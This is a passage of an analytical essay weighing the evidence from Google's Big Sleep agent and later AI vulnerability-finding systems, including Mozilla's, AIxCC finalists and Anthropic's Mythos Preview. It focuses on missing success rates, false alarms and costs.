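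Big Sleep's 2024 run only partly fits this explanation, because the agent identified the false assumption only after the program had crashed. In April 2026 Mozilla wrote, in a passage quoted by LWN, that just months earlier computers had been "completely incapable" of finding bugs by reasoning through source code. The SQLite find suggests that this was a slight exaggeration.

Of the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April 2026, its language-model system found about 345, fuzzing and other internal methods found fewer than 40, and outsiders reported 41. But this was not a controlled comparison. Years of fuzzing had already removed many of the bugs that fuzzers find easily, and the new method was working through a backlog, much as AFL had done with SQLite in 2015. Big Sleep's lead over a fuzzer was far smaller in the figures Groß published for Chrome's V8 engine.

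Developers also increasingly combine the two methods. Mozilla built its language-model system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure, and the models write and run test cases to check suspected bugs. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) presents a system that marks suspicious places in the code and aims fuzzers at them. In its developers' tests, the system found 36 of the 40 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final, compared with 26 for Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The 36 included 9 of the 12 vulnerabilities that most teams had missed.

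## How much one success could show

The SQLite bug proved that a language model with a code browser and a debugger could find a real flaw in well-tested software, and hardly anyone disputed that. But a single find could not show how often the agent would succeed, what each success would cost or how well the method would work on other programs.

Google was fairly modest about what the result showed. After the project's first extensive trial on real software, Google Project Zero described it as "still in the research stage" and called its results "minor" next to the leap in bug-finding that followed the release of AFL. ITPro quoted the words "highly experimental" and advised readers in its headline not to hold their breath for "game-changing AI bug hunting tools".

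The announcement also contained a broader statement: "When provided with the right tools, current LLMs can perform vulnerability research." One find supports this if "can" means "sometimes can", but it doesn't show how often LLMs succeed, which anyone deciding whether to use such a tool needs to know.

Lee Neely, an editor of the security newsletter SANS NewsBites, raised a different limit in its *Google 'Big Sleep' LLM Tool Finds Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2024). Neely thought language models could add to a company's software testing, but noted that the method used "information from fixed flaws to find new flaws". Even in the successful run, someone had to give the agent a starting point, in this case an ordinary code change. Most code in a mature program is old, and the trial was not designed to search it without such a lead.

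### What the announcement left out

The former Google employee on Hacker News who called the post "glorified marketing" also complained that it listed many contributors without explaining what they did, barely explained the bug, and filled the space with selected responses from the model. The commenter suspected that the team had orders to get a result, "eventually got it, and wrote it up".

The complaint about the explanation is unfair, since Google printed the faulty code and identified the line that writes outside the array. The complaint about selection is more serious. The excerpts come from a run that worked, and readers cannot tell how typical it was. Google said the model often used `generate_series` immediately and in other cases looked through the available tables first, so the team had evidently watched several runs, but it did not say how many there were or how many failed. In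 June, by contrast, Glazunov and Brand had reported how many attempts the model got at each benchmark task.

The number of commits tried shows how much the agent depended on a lucky starting point. Finding one bug in 20 commits would make this a promising way to check new code, but if it took 2,000, the agent may have needed an unusually helpful commit. The number of runs per commit also matters, because a language model can take a different path each time. An agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts on the right commit is useful only to someone who can pay for 200 runs.

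False alarms are harder to judge because Google did not report how many other crashes the agent produced. An automatic crash check like Naptime's rules out many imaginary bugs, but some crashes are harmless, such as those caused by a mistaken assertion in a debug build. A person has to sort the dangerous crashes from the rest.

Google also did not report the cost or the hours its staff spent. Its staff filtered the commits, adjusted the agent's instructions, and judged how dangerous the crash was. If this took experts several weeks, they might have found as much by reading the code themselves.

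### Ten runs or ten thousand

Suppose an agent finds one real bug, each run costs $5, and one run in five produces a false alarm that takes an expert half an hour to dismiss. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the missing figures for cost and false alarms could change the meaning of the find.

| | 10 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate | 10% | 0.01% |
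| Computing cost | $50 | $50,000 |
| False alarms | 2 | 2,000 |
| Expert time spent on them | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |

If one success took 10 runs, a small project could use the agent every week, but if it took 10,000, the false alarms alone would take up about half of an expert's working year. Even a published run count would leave the true success rate very uncertain, because the estimate would rest on a single success. For one success in 10 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

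In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan reported using OpenAI's o3 model to examine file-sharing code in the Linux kernel (summarised in Willison, 2026). In 8 of 100 runs, the model found a flaw he already knew about. In another 100 runs, with more code to read, it found a new flaw once. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. The new flaw was real despite the low success rate, and other researchers could estimate the cost of a similar search.

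### What the model already knew

Google's researchers said that the agent "already seems to know a lot more about SQLite than we do". SQLite's source code and documentation are public, and programmers have discussed them for years, so the model had probably seen much of this in training. It cannot have memorised a report of the bug, because the bug was only weeks old and the developers did not know about it. But its familiarity with SQLite let it take shortcuts, so it might do worse on an obscure library or a company's private code.

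Later work on Chrome suggests that this is a real handicap but that engineers can reduce it. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a bug-finding system that uses a knowledge base of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and its entire history of code changes. The Chrome team also encourages developers to write files that explain which parts of the program should trust each other.

There is also some evidence from private code, most of which the models had probably never seen. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that Google's security firm Mandiant ran a chain of AI agents while investigating the theft of corporate code. In two days the agents found more than 100 high-severity flaws that Mandiant verified. The same tool had produced tens of thousands of findings over ten months, but that figure means little without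 knowing what share were real.

### A contest with known totals

The AIxCC final in August 2025 provided much of what Google's announcement lacked. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, so they could count what the systems missed as well as what they found. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. Each task cost about $152 on average.

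DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, then corrected the total to 63. The correction raised the detection rate from 77% to 86% although no more flaws had been found, which illustrates how much the rate depends on the total.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and 6 in C. No detection rate can be calculated for these because nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained. The $152 is also a price per task, not per bug, and the teams had spent up to two years building their systems. Still, outsiders could examine the results in detail. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) drew on the systems' source code, records of their runs and discussions with every finalist team. This review was not wholly independent, since Hanqing Zhao of Team Atlanta co-wrote it, but DARPA was making the systems and contest data public for others to check.

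### Big Sleep's later record

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which it said was known only to attackers who were about to use it. The company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack.

Human analysts played a large part. The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* cites a Google spokesperson, who said the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not immediately identify it. The group passed its "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. The agent had a much better starting point than in 2024, because people already knew there was a flaw to find.

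This result was more useful than the 2024 bug, which was fixed before any official release. But it is weak evidence of how well Big Sleep searches without such clues. Google declined to identify the attackers or describe the indicators, so outsiders cannot check how close the attack was. Google also called the flaw "critical", but The Hacker News (2025) gives its CVSS score as 7.2, which CVSS labels "high".

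The following month Google announced 20 more flaws in open-source projects including the video library FFmpeg, the image editor ImageMagick and the database Redis. The flaws' impact ranged from low to high, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*, that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention. A human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

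The batch made it much less likely that the SQLite find was a fluke or depended on special knowledge of one program. But Google did not provide the missing totals, saying only that the flaws came from a "large scale run". A Slashdot reader objected that anyone who submits 10,000 poor AI-generated reports will include 20 good ones by chance, and that "without knowing what the base rate is" nobody could judge the achievement. The comparison does not match what developers experienced, because Google's human check kept the rejected reports from reaching them. The objection still applies to the effort involved, because Google's experts may have had to read those reports.

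Confirmation from outside Google came in November 2025, when Apple credited Big Sleep with finding five flaws in WebKit, the engine of its Safari browser. Two of them could corrupt memory. Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.2* credits Big Sleep with another. Google also released an emergency Chrome update for a high-severity V8 flaw that Big Sleep had found, according to BeyondMachines' *Google releases emergency security update for Chrome V8 Engine flaw*.

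However, a count of flaws can hide large differences in their importance. The website It's FOSS described a dispute over a bug that Big Sleep reported to FFmpeg's developers. The bug was in code for decoding a LucasArts video format and affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game. FFmpeg is widely used, but few people rely on that code.

By July 2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender, a companion agent, were checking every change to Chrome's code once a day. Google said the two had stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May. This work is close to Big Sleep's task in the SQLite trial, when Google also hoped to fix flaws before release. The latest published count of Big Sleep's own finds is Groß's count for V8. Chrome's larger total of 1,072 security fixes in two releases includes flaws found by any method, and Google did not say how many came from Big Sleep.

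### Bug-finding at scale in 2026

Other groups' results were even larger. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL published 12 new vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quoted the company's account with approval. AISLE also said it had found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers. That share is more informative than a total because it compares AISLE with everyone else looking for flaws in OpenSSL, but it does not show how many false reports the system produced.

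Anthropic published more of the missing numbers for Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in April as a general-purpose model unusually good at computer security. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or hundreds of dollars for each. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash a machine repeatedly through a null pointer. This flaw would not count as "exploitable" under the narrow definition that separated Big Sleep's bug from Team Atlanta's, although it was plainly worth fixing.

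Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also gives a false-alarm rate. The model scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. The model was therefore better at recognising bugs than at judging their severity, which Google's staff had done themselves in 2024.

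In 2024 Google hoped that an agent's explanations would make sorting and fixing bugs take less work. Two years later, people were struggling to keep up with the reports. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported, partly because many reports were recent, and some developers asked Anthropic to slow down. At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to fix Firefox.

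In May 2026 SQLite's own developers were also getting so many AI-generated bug reports on their forum, "of varying quality", that they opened a separate forum for them, Willison wrote. The developers accept such reports if they include a test case that reproduces the bug, which Big Sleep had supplied in 2024. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, had complained that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI help. By April 2026 he was spending hours a day on reports, many of them "really good".

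These results show that AI bug-hunting could become useful, but they are much weaker evidence about Big Sleep's abilities in 2024, because the later systems used stronger models. Mozilla had tried models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on Firefox's code and found that they produced too many false positives to use widely. In those early experiments, the models only read code. Mozilla's later system also ran tests, as Big Sleep already did in 2024, so Mozilla's success is better evidence for the design of Google's agent than for the abilities of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

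The wider effect also took time to appear in Firefox. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in each month of 2025, and 25 in January 2026. The number rose to 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them, but the two effects can't be separated using the monthly totals alone. To measure what Big Sleep could do in 2024, someone would need to rerun the original agent on the same commits and count the results, or Google could publish the figures from its first trial.
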